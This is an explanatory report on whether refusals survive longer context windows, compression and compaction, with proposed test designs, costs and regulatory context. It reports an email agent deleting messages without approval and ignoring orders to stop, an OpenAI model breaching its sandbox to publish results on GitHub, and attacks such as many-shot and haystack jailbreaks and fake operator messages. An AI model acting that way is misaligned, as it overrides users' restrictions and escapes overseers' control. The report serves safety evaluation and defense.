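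A maximum can only rise as text is added, so false alarms remain a risk on long harmless inputs. Kramár and colleagues included long samples of ordinary traffic in their tests for this reason. They also passed cases the probe was uncertain about to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model. One combination of probe and Flash made fewer errors than Flash alone and cost about a fiftieth as much to run. Google has since deployed probes of this kind in Gemini, though the new methods did not greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapted to them.

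The headline results of these two papers do not include a detection rate for inputs that fill a million-token window. A probe also depends on the chat model's internal activity, which continued pretraining changes, so a developer who extends a finished model would have to check the probe again and probably retrain it.

### Compressing a request can weaken refusals

A company can also compress a long input until it fits in the window the model had during safety training. In principle, this could make extending the window unnecessary. One approach uses an encoder, a separate network that turns text into a much smaller set of vectors. The chat model then processes the vectors in place of the text.

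Nguyen and Lin (2026), in *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?*, tested whether four chat models still refused harmful requests that an encoder had compressed. They used two kinds of encoder, ICAE and ARC, and measured refusals on their own requests and on HarmBench.

| Model and encoder | Own requests: text → compressed | HarmBench: text → compressed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC | 96% → 37% | 84% → 47.5% |
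| Llama-2-7B-Chat, ICAE | 97% → 86% | 99% → 77% |
| Mistral-7B v0.2, ICAE | 63% → 11% | 57.5% → 16.5% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3, ARC | 21% → 9% | 28.5% → 23.5% |

The likely cause is that developers train these encoders to preserve a text's content, and nothing in that training rewards preserving whatever triggers a refusal. Earlier research had linked refusals to a particular direction in a model's internal activity. In the two models with ICAE encoders, harmful requests produced strong activity in this direction when they arrived as text, but not when they arrived as vectors.

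These figures probably overstate the danger in ordinary use. The experiment compressed the whole request, whereas most such systems compress only a long document and leave the user's question as text. The measure also counts every answer that isn't a refusal as a failure, even if the answer is too muddled to help anyone.

The loss was largely reversible in the ICAE models. Nguyen and Lin calculated how the vectors change when a request carries a note that it breaks safety guidelines, then added that change to vectors that seemed to encode something harmful. At the strongest setting, refusals on HarmBench rose to 97.5% for Llama 2 and 57.5% for Mistral, close to or equal to their rates with plain text. The models still refused almost no harmless requests. The method needs a fixed number of vectors, so it doesn't work with ARC.

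### Agents that lose a user's restrictions

Agents more often use compaction, in which a language model summarizes the work so far and the summary replaces the original history. The agent can then continue past its window's limit, but the summary may leave out something the user said.

This appears to have happened to Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta, in February 2026. Yue asked an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, to suggest emails to delete and to wait for approval before acting. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent began deleting emails without approval and continued despite repeated orders to stop. In a post that Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog, Yue explained that the same instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which "lost my original instruction".

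This is Yue's own diagnosis, and it may be incomplete. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue had tried beforehand to delete every instruction telling the agent to be proactive, but may have missed one. A lost instruction also can't explain why the agent ignored new orders to stop.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Lost in Context Compaction*, using a simulated inbox and an agent based on gpt-oss-120b. Across 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email without approval before compaction at 100,000 tokens, but it did so in 30 sessions afterwards. Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the restriction. Unapproved deletions followed in 28 of the 75 sessions where it was missing and in 2 of the 25 where it remained. Repeating the restriction in the next message reduced the number of sessions with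 unapproved deletions from 30 to 13.

In a broader test with 15 different restrictions, the compaction methods kept 17% on average. Most of the conversations were artificial, with one restriction placed at the start of 100,000 tokens of other material. Even when the restrictions occurred naturally in programming tasks, no method kept more than 29%.

Compaction mostly weakens rules that exist only in the conversation. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models a rule, compacted the history, and then asked for something the rule prohibited. Violations rose from 0% to 30%. The increase was 50 percentage points for arbitrary company rules, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, but only 6 for actions that safety training already discourages, such as revealing someone's social security number. Compaction thus seems to do little damage to safety training itself, at least for plain requests,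 but it can erase the restrictions that make an agent safe for a particular user.

Rules in the system message, where the operator puts its standing instructions, survived because the software did not summarise that part. Storing other rules separately and adding them back after each summary, which Chen calls pinning, also reduced violations to 0%. Pinning used about 47 tokens, and agents still completed 99% of permitted tasks. Wang and colleagues used a small model to pick out restrictions from the user's messages automatically. It kept more than 90% of them, and models then chose the permitted action in 93–96% of test questions. Pinning is less secure against deception, as agents broke pinned rules 17% of the time when a fake operator message said that the rules had changed.

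Compaction also gives a company a safety reason to want a longer window. In Chen's experiments, violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds of compaction, and an agent with an 8,000-token window would need many more rounds than one with a million-token window. But Wang and colleagues found that summaries of shorter histories keep more of the user's restrictions, up to about 90% at 10,000 tokens in one set of conversations. They measured single summaries rather than whole sessions, so it is not clear which effect would be larger over a long task.

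## What evidence would show that the longer window is safe

A developer who has extended a safety-trained model needs separate evidence for retention, transfer and resistance. Seven steps would supply most of it:

1. Run short safety tests before and after the extension.
2. Put the same requests into longer and longer inputs.
3. Pair each harmful task with a harmless twin.
4. Measure log-probabilities as well as refusals.
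5. Attack the model at full length.
6. Check for over-refusal.
7. Test the whole product with its filters on.

The cheapest tests come first, so that a model that fails them can go back for repair before anyone pays for million-token prompts.

### Short requests before and after the extension

Developers should give the original and extended models the same short requests, both harmful and harmless, under the same settings. This directly tests whether the extended model still handles short requests as the original did, and it takes very little compute. Meta extended Llama 3's window in six stages and checked retrieval and short-text skills at each stage before continuing. A developer extending a safety-trained model could make refusal behavior a third condition for continuing.

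Testers can detect a small change in refusals with fewer requests if they give both models the same ones and compare the replies to each. Suppose the old model declines 63% of harmful requests and the new one 60%. If each model got its own random set of requests, a tester would need about 4,100 per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If both models get the same requests, most of the replies will agree, and only the requests where they differ affect the comparison. If only the old model declines 5% of all the requests and only the new model declines another 2%, about 600 requests are enough for the same chance of detection.

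The developer should decide before the test how large a drop in safety is acceptable. Otherwise, a small test that finds "no significant difference" can pass a model that has become much less safe.

The tester should also draw several random replies to each request. For their benchmark *LongSafety*, Lu and colleagues used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. This makes results repeatable, which suits a comparison of two models. But chat products usually pick tokens with some randomness, and a model that declines a request 95% of the time under those conditions would look perfectly safe on that request under greedy decoding.

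### The same requests at greater lengths

To test transfer, the developer puts the same requests into inputs of different lengths, such as 8,000, 32,000, 128,000, 500,000 and a million tokens. If the old window was 8,000 tokens, the results at that length can be compared with the retention test. The longest input has to fill the new window, because users and attackers can fill it too.

Tests need to vary both the filler and the position of the task, since each changed the results in earlier experiments. They could start with the four kinds of filler that Hadeliya and colleagues used. Random tokens show the effect of length alone, unrelated fiction and related encyclopedia articles are closer to real documents, and descriptions of other tasks compete with the request for the model's attention. Hadeliya and colleagues put the filler either before the task, to imitate a long history of work,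 or after it, to imitate a user who adds material to a request. It would also help to test the task in the middle of the text, because guard models did worst there.

Each harmful task also needs a harmless twin that takes the same skills, as in AgentHarm. Without the twin, a tester can't distinguish a model that declines from one that is lost, and the two can even cancel out. In this invented example, the last column is the share of harmful tasks that the model attempts multiplied by its success rate on harmless ones:

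| Input | Declines harmful tasks | Completes harmless tasks | Harmful tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 95% | 80% | 4% |
| Full window | 80% | 20% | 4% |
| Full window, after its long-context skill improves | 80% | 80% | 16% |

The model completes the same number of harmful tasks in the first two rows but attempts four times as many in the second. Counting only completed tasks would hide this increase until a later update makes the model better at long inputs and it completes more of the harmful tasks it attempts.

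Such updates are already happening. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8% and GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on a test of finding one of eight similar items in 512,000 to a million tokens of text. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025), which studies harmless filler, also reports that refusals fall much faster than general ability as the input grows. Incompetence with long inputs is therefore a poor safeguard.

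### What a clean result proves

Suppose the model declines all 300 harmful requests in a test. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean results would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. In general, *n* trials without a failure give an upper limit of roughly 3/*n*:

| Clean trials | Upper limit on the failure rate |
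|---|---|
| 44 | 6.6% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

One failure in 300 raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 1.6%. Even with a limit of 1%, a large service that receives 10,000 harmful requests a day might answer 100 of them.

The limit holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs. If a model passes every test with requests at the end of 128,000 tokens of fiction, the resulting limit does not cover requests in the middle of a million tokens of legal documents. In one test, GPT-6 Astra never attacked infrastructure outside its assigned task, but OpenAI similarly says this does not establish that the model would respect every boundary in real use.

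The trials also have to be independent. AgentHarm's public test set has 176 prompts, but they are four versions each of 44 tasks. A model that declines one version of a task will probably decline the others, so 176 refusals are weaker evidence than refusals on 176 separate tasks, and perhaps little stronger than refusals on 44. Similarly, asking one question 300 times provides less evidence than asking 300 different questions.

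Testing many conditions also loosens the limit on the failure rate. Five lengths, three positions and four fillers make 60 combinations. If the model passes all 300 trials in each, the 1% limit applies to any one combination chosen in advance, but the limit that covers all 60 at once with 95% confidence is about 2.3%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 700 trials per combination, with no failures.

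All of this evidence depends on telling safe replies from unsafe ones, which is harder with long inputs. *LongSafety* gives the example of a model that repeats attack methods from a document to explain how to defend against them. A judge that hasn't understood the document may call this reply unsafe. Lu and colleagues therefore split the judging among three language-model roles. One lists what safe and unsafe answers to the instruction might look like, another summarises the relevant parts of the document, and a third uses both to judge the reply. Together they were right 92% of the time.

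An automated judge that is accurate enough for a benchmark can still make rare failures hard to count. If it wrongly flagged 8% of safe replies, a perfectly safe model would show about 24 failures in 300, so people would have to read every flagged reply. Missed failures matter much less when the judge flags none. If it overlooked 8% of harmful replies, the upper limit on the failure rate would rise only from 1% to about 1.1%.

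### What the full set of lengths costs

The table gives the cost of running 300 harmful requests in all 12 combinations of position and filler at each length. The costs are based on OpenAI's price for GPT-6 Astra, $10 per million input tokens. Replies would add only a few hundred dollars.

| Input length | Tokens | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 29 million | $290 |
| 32,000 | 115 million | $1,150 |
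| 128,000 | 461 million | $4,600 |
| 500,000 | 1.8 billion | $18,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.6 billion | $36,000 |
| All five | 6 billion | $60,000 |

Running the harmless twins as well doubles the total to 12 billion tokens and $120,000. A leading AI company could easily afford this, but most academic groups could not. Hadeliya and colleagues stopped their harmless tests of GPT-5 at 10,000 tokens of filler partly because of the cost.

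A company that runs its own model pays for computation instead. Reading a token takes about a third as much computation as training on it, so reading six billion tokens would still take more computation than training on the one billion tokens used to extend UltraLong-8B. For a small team, proper testing could be the largest expense of the project.

Caching the filler could cut the cost by up to about half. When the request comes last, the model can process the filler once and reuse the result for all 300 requests, and when the request is in the middle, it can reuse the result for the first half of the filler. But the requests would then share the same filler, which makes the trials less independent.

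A better way to save money is to start with only a few trials per combination. If the tester assigns each of the 300 requests to one of the 60 combinations, the whole test takes about 100 million tokens and costs $1,000. Each combination then gets only five trials, and five trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of 45%. But across combinations, each length gets 60 trials, each filler 75 and each position 100, which is enough to find a large weakness. The tester can then run 300 or more trials at full length with the filler and position that produced the most failures, at about $3,000 per 300 trials.

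Testing only up to 128,000 tokens and extrapolating would cost a tenth as much as running the full set, but the evidence would be much weaker because models' behavior doesn't always change smoothly with context length. For example, GPT-4.1-nano's refusals rose with added filler and then fell, so a trend line through the shorter tests would have wrongly predicted a further rise.

Shorter tests are more useful for rejecting a model than for approving one. If refusals are already falling at 128,000 tokens, the developer can go back to training without running longer tests, but if refusals are steady, the longer tests are still necessary.

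### Measuring the slope

Refusal counts can't show changes in very rare failures, so the developer should also measure log-probabilities. Anil and colleagues point out that a curve fitted to these log-probabilities also forecasts how long an attack has to be to succeed.

The developer would fit the many-shot curve before and after the extension. The old window holds only about 30 harmful examples, so the two curves overlap from 1 to 30. A lower starting level or a steeper slope in that range would mean that the extension had weakened the model's resistance, even if the model still declined every request. From 30 examples to the 3,700 that fit into a million tokens, there is no old curve to compare against, so the developer has to check whether the new curve continues as its first part predicts.

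This takes relatively little computation. As a model processes a prompt, it computes a probability for every next token, including the tokens of the invented answers. One pass over a prompt of 3,700 examples therefore gives the probability of the second answer after one example, of the third after two, and so on. A hundred such full-length requests, with the examples in random order, would trace the curve at every length.

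The developer should keep the curves for individual requests as well as the average, since the model's behavior may change suddenly on a few requests while staying stable on the rest. The developer should also compare the forecast with actual replies at several context lengths, because the forecast can be very imprecise, as it was for Ackerman and Panickssery's Llama model.

Outsiders often can't run this test. Anil and colleagues had to leave out Google DeepMind's models because those models did not provide log-probabilities. For a closed model, the public depends on the developer to run the test and publish the results.

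### Attacks at full length

The minimum evidence is the model's results on a fixed list of long attacks. The list should include many-shot prompts on varied subjects, many-shot prompts combined with another jailbreak, long lists of harmless exchanges, and requests whose harmful aim appears only when the model combines several passages. It should also include the attack from *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, which hides a harmful goal in a long, harmless text on a related subject. This attack contains no harmful examples for a filter or a specially trained model to recognise.

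Fixed lists of jailbreak prompts go out of date, and a developer may have trained on the attacks in them. OpenAI tries to allow for this in its tests of GPT-6 Astra. Half of its fixed prompts come from an attacker model that produced none of the training data. A second test uses attackers that read the model's replies and change their approach over several turns. If the attackers get *n* attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

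A low average success rate for attacks is not enough to show that the longer window is safe, because an attacker can try many times. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds. An attacker who paid $10 for each million-token prompt would have an even chance of at least one success after 69 attempts, which would cost $690. Someone running a downloaded model on their own hardware would not pay by the token.

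Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes an automated attacker for cybersecurity tasks. The attacker can send up to 400 messages, learns when the safeguards have blocked it, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. The same design would work for testing an extended model if the attacker could also fill the window. If every message contained a million tokens, a full 400-message session would use 400 million tokens and cost $4,000 at GPT-6 Astra's price.

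In their paper on many-shot jailbreaking, Anil and colleagues suggest that companies set up two opposing teams even for updates that seem minor. One tries to make the update safe, and the other looks for attacks nobody has thought of. For a longer window, the second team should include people who didn't build the extension or choose its training data.

### Over-refusal and the whole product

The harmless twins already show whether the model refuses ordinary tasks more often as inputs get longer. But a model could pass all the tests described so far by refusing any long input that contains the word "weapon". The developer should therefore add long documents that are harmless but full of alarming words, such as a crime novel, a court file or a moderator's collection of abusive messages.

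Anthropic reports harmful and legitimate requests side by side for Fable 5.1, which makes this trade-off visible. These results are for single requests in seven languages:

| Setting | Harmful requests: harmless reply | Sensitive but legitimate requests: refused |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 94.67% | 0% |
| Claude.ai, with its system prompt | 99.53% | 0.34% |

The system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, prevented most of the remaining failures while slightly increasing refusals. It had an even larger effect in conversations about suicide and self-harm, where the share of conversations with appropriate replies throughout rose from 60% to 94%. But a system prompt comes at the start of the input, so in a full window it may be 900,000 tokens from the latest message. Its benefit at that distance needs to be tested separately.

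The developer should run the tests without filters, because a good classifier can mask a decline in the model's own refusals. The developer should also run them with filters to see what users will get, including the false alarms that long harmless documents set off.

A filter can also switch the conversation to a different model. When some of Fable 5.1's classifiers are triggered, an older Claude model takes over. Anthropic repeated its behavioural tests with this switching in place and found slightly worse results on several measures, because the older model was less well aligned, though it was also less able to help with anything dangerous. Tests of a product with a longer window therefore have to cover how the replacement model handles the same long input.

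Some failures will appear only in use. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that its tests had missed unwanted behaviour in an internal model built to work alone for long periods. The model was told to post its results only to Slack, but it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and then published the results on GitHub, whereas earlier models had given up. OpenAI paused access, turned such incidents into new tests and replayed some of the situations with new safeguards before it restored limited use.

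OpenAI concluded that tests should be as long as the model's runs in practice. A company extending a context window could first release it to a few customers, monitor the longest inputs closely and add every failure to its tests.

### An experiment to settle the order of training

These tests would show whether one particular model is safe, but not whether it would have been safer if the developer had extended the window before safety training. Finding that out takes an experiment in which only the order of the two steps changes.

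The starting point would be a pretrained model with an 8,000-token window and about eight billion weights. Four groups of copies would get the same short safety examples and the same general instruction data:

- **Safety first:** all the safety training, then the extension.
- **Extension first:** the extension, then all the safety training.
- **Both sides:** half the safety training, the extension, then the other half.
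- **No extension:** all the safety training, then further training on the extension's documents cut into pieces of 8,000 tokens.

The last group is necessary because almost any further training can weaken refusals. If this group loses as much safety on short requests as the safety-first group does, the longer window and the new position encoding did not cause the loss.

Each group needs at least three runs with different random seeds, since two runs of the same recipe can differ by a few points. At the pace of the million-token UltraLong model, the nine extensions would take under two days on the same hardware. The researchers would then test every model at all five lengths, using harmless twins, the many-shot curve and an over-refusal test. They should not rank a group best if it is safer only because it refuses everything.

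| Result | What it would favour |
|---|---|
| Safety first and extension first do equally well at every length | Either order. A company could extend a finished chat model without much worry. |
| Safety first does worse on short and long requests alike, and both sides does as well as extension first | Extending late is acceptable if some safety training follows. |
| Safety first matches extension first on short requests but does worse on long ones | Extension first, or more safety training at the new lengths. |
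| Safety first does better | Safety first. Early refusals would have become part of the skills that the extension carries to new lengths. |
| All the extended groups resist short attacks but fail against long ones | Neither order. Long safety examples and outside safeguards would matter more. |

A second round would replace some of the short safety examples with long ones in any safety training that follows the extension. The safety-first group can't use the long ones because they don't fit into its window during safety training. Comparing the two rounds would separate the effect of training order from the effect of longer safety examples.

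A result from a model with eight billion weights might not hold for a much larger one, since larger models learn faster from examples in a prompt. But it would be better evidence than any now available, and training the models would cost a large developer little.

### What developers report

Developers rarely break down their published safety results by input length. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, which accepts about a million tokens, OpenAI says the model is much more robust to jailbreaks than its predecessor, "including across longer trajectories". The card's sections on harmful requests and jailbreaks break down the results by subject and by the attacker's number of attempts, but don't give separate refusal rates for, say, 10,000 and 900,000 tokens.

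OpenAI can test at those lengths, since its page announcing the model lists separate retrieval scores for inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and of 512,000 to a million. Customers could learn a great deal about how well safety training transfers from a table of refusals with the same two columns.

Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1, the predecessor of the million-token Fable 5.2, is more than 200 pages long and has a heading for long context under its capability tests but none under its tests of harmful requests. In a list of possible blind spots, Anthropic says its automated audit has "more limited coverage of long trajectories", although the audit does simulate compaction. The company also says the model's handling of long conversations needs work, because the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set.

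Developers would have to collect new data, because the existing results include too few conversations to divide by length. The 60% score for conversations about self-harm has a margin of error of ±14 points. If that is a 95% margin, it corresponds to about 50 independent conversations. Splitting those among five lengths would leave about ten for each, too few to detect anything but a very large drop in the score. Most of the expense of collecting new data would come from the longest conversations.

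Companies may run such tests without publishing them, but customers can't rely on results they haven't seen. Neither can a company that plans to extend a published model's context window and wants to know how safe the model was beforehand.

### Whether the rules require new tests

Neither of the main sets of rules for advanced models lists a longer context window as a change that calls for new safety tests, but both have broader wording that could cover it.

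The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to tell the companies that build on them the maximum size of inputs and outputs, and gives the length of the context window as an example. The July 2025 code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, covers safety testing. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models and requires signatories to update their safety report if a model's capabilities, tendencies or means of acting change materially, for example through further post-training, new tools or more computation per answer. Extending the window from 8,000 tokens to a million could well count as a material change, but the developer makes the first judgement.

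California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a transparency report when a developer releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The law lets large developers decide which modifications are substantial, but they have to explain in their published frameworks how they decide. Anthropic says it uses a single document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet both the California law and the EU code. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it. A much longer window might also qualify as a significant change.

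These rules are mainly about catastrophes. SB 53 focuses on events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. If a model started explaining how to read a partner's private messages after processing 500,000 tokens of paperwork, the harm would fall far below that level.

The rules also don't cover most companies that extend someone else's model. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and California's threshold for a frontier model is 10²⁶. Training Llama-3.1-8B took somewhat under 10²⁴. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. The UltraLong extension used far less than that.
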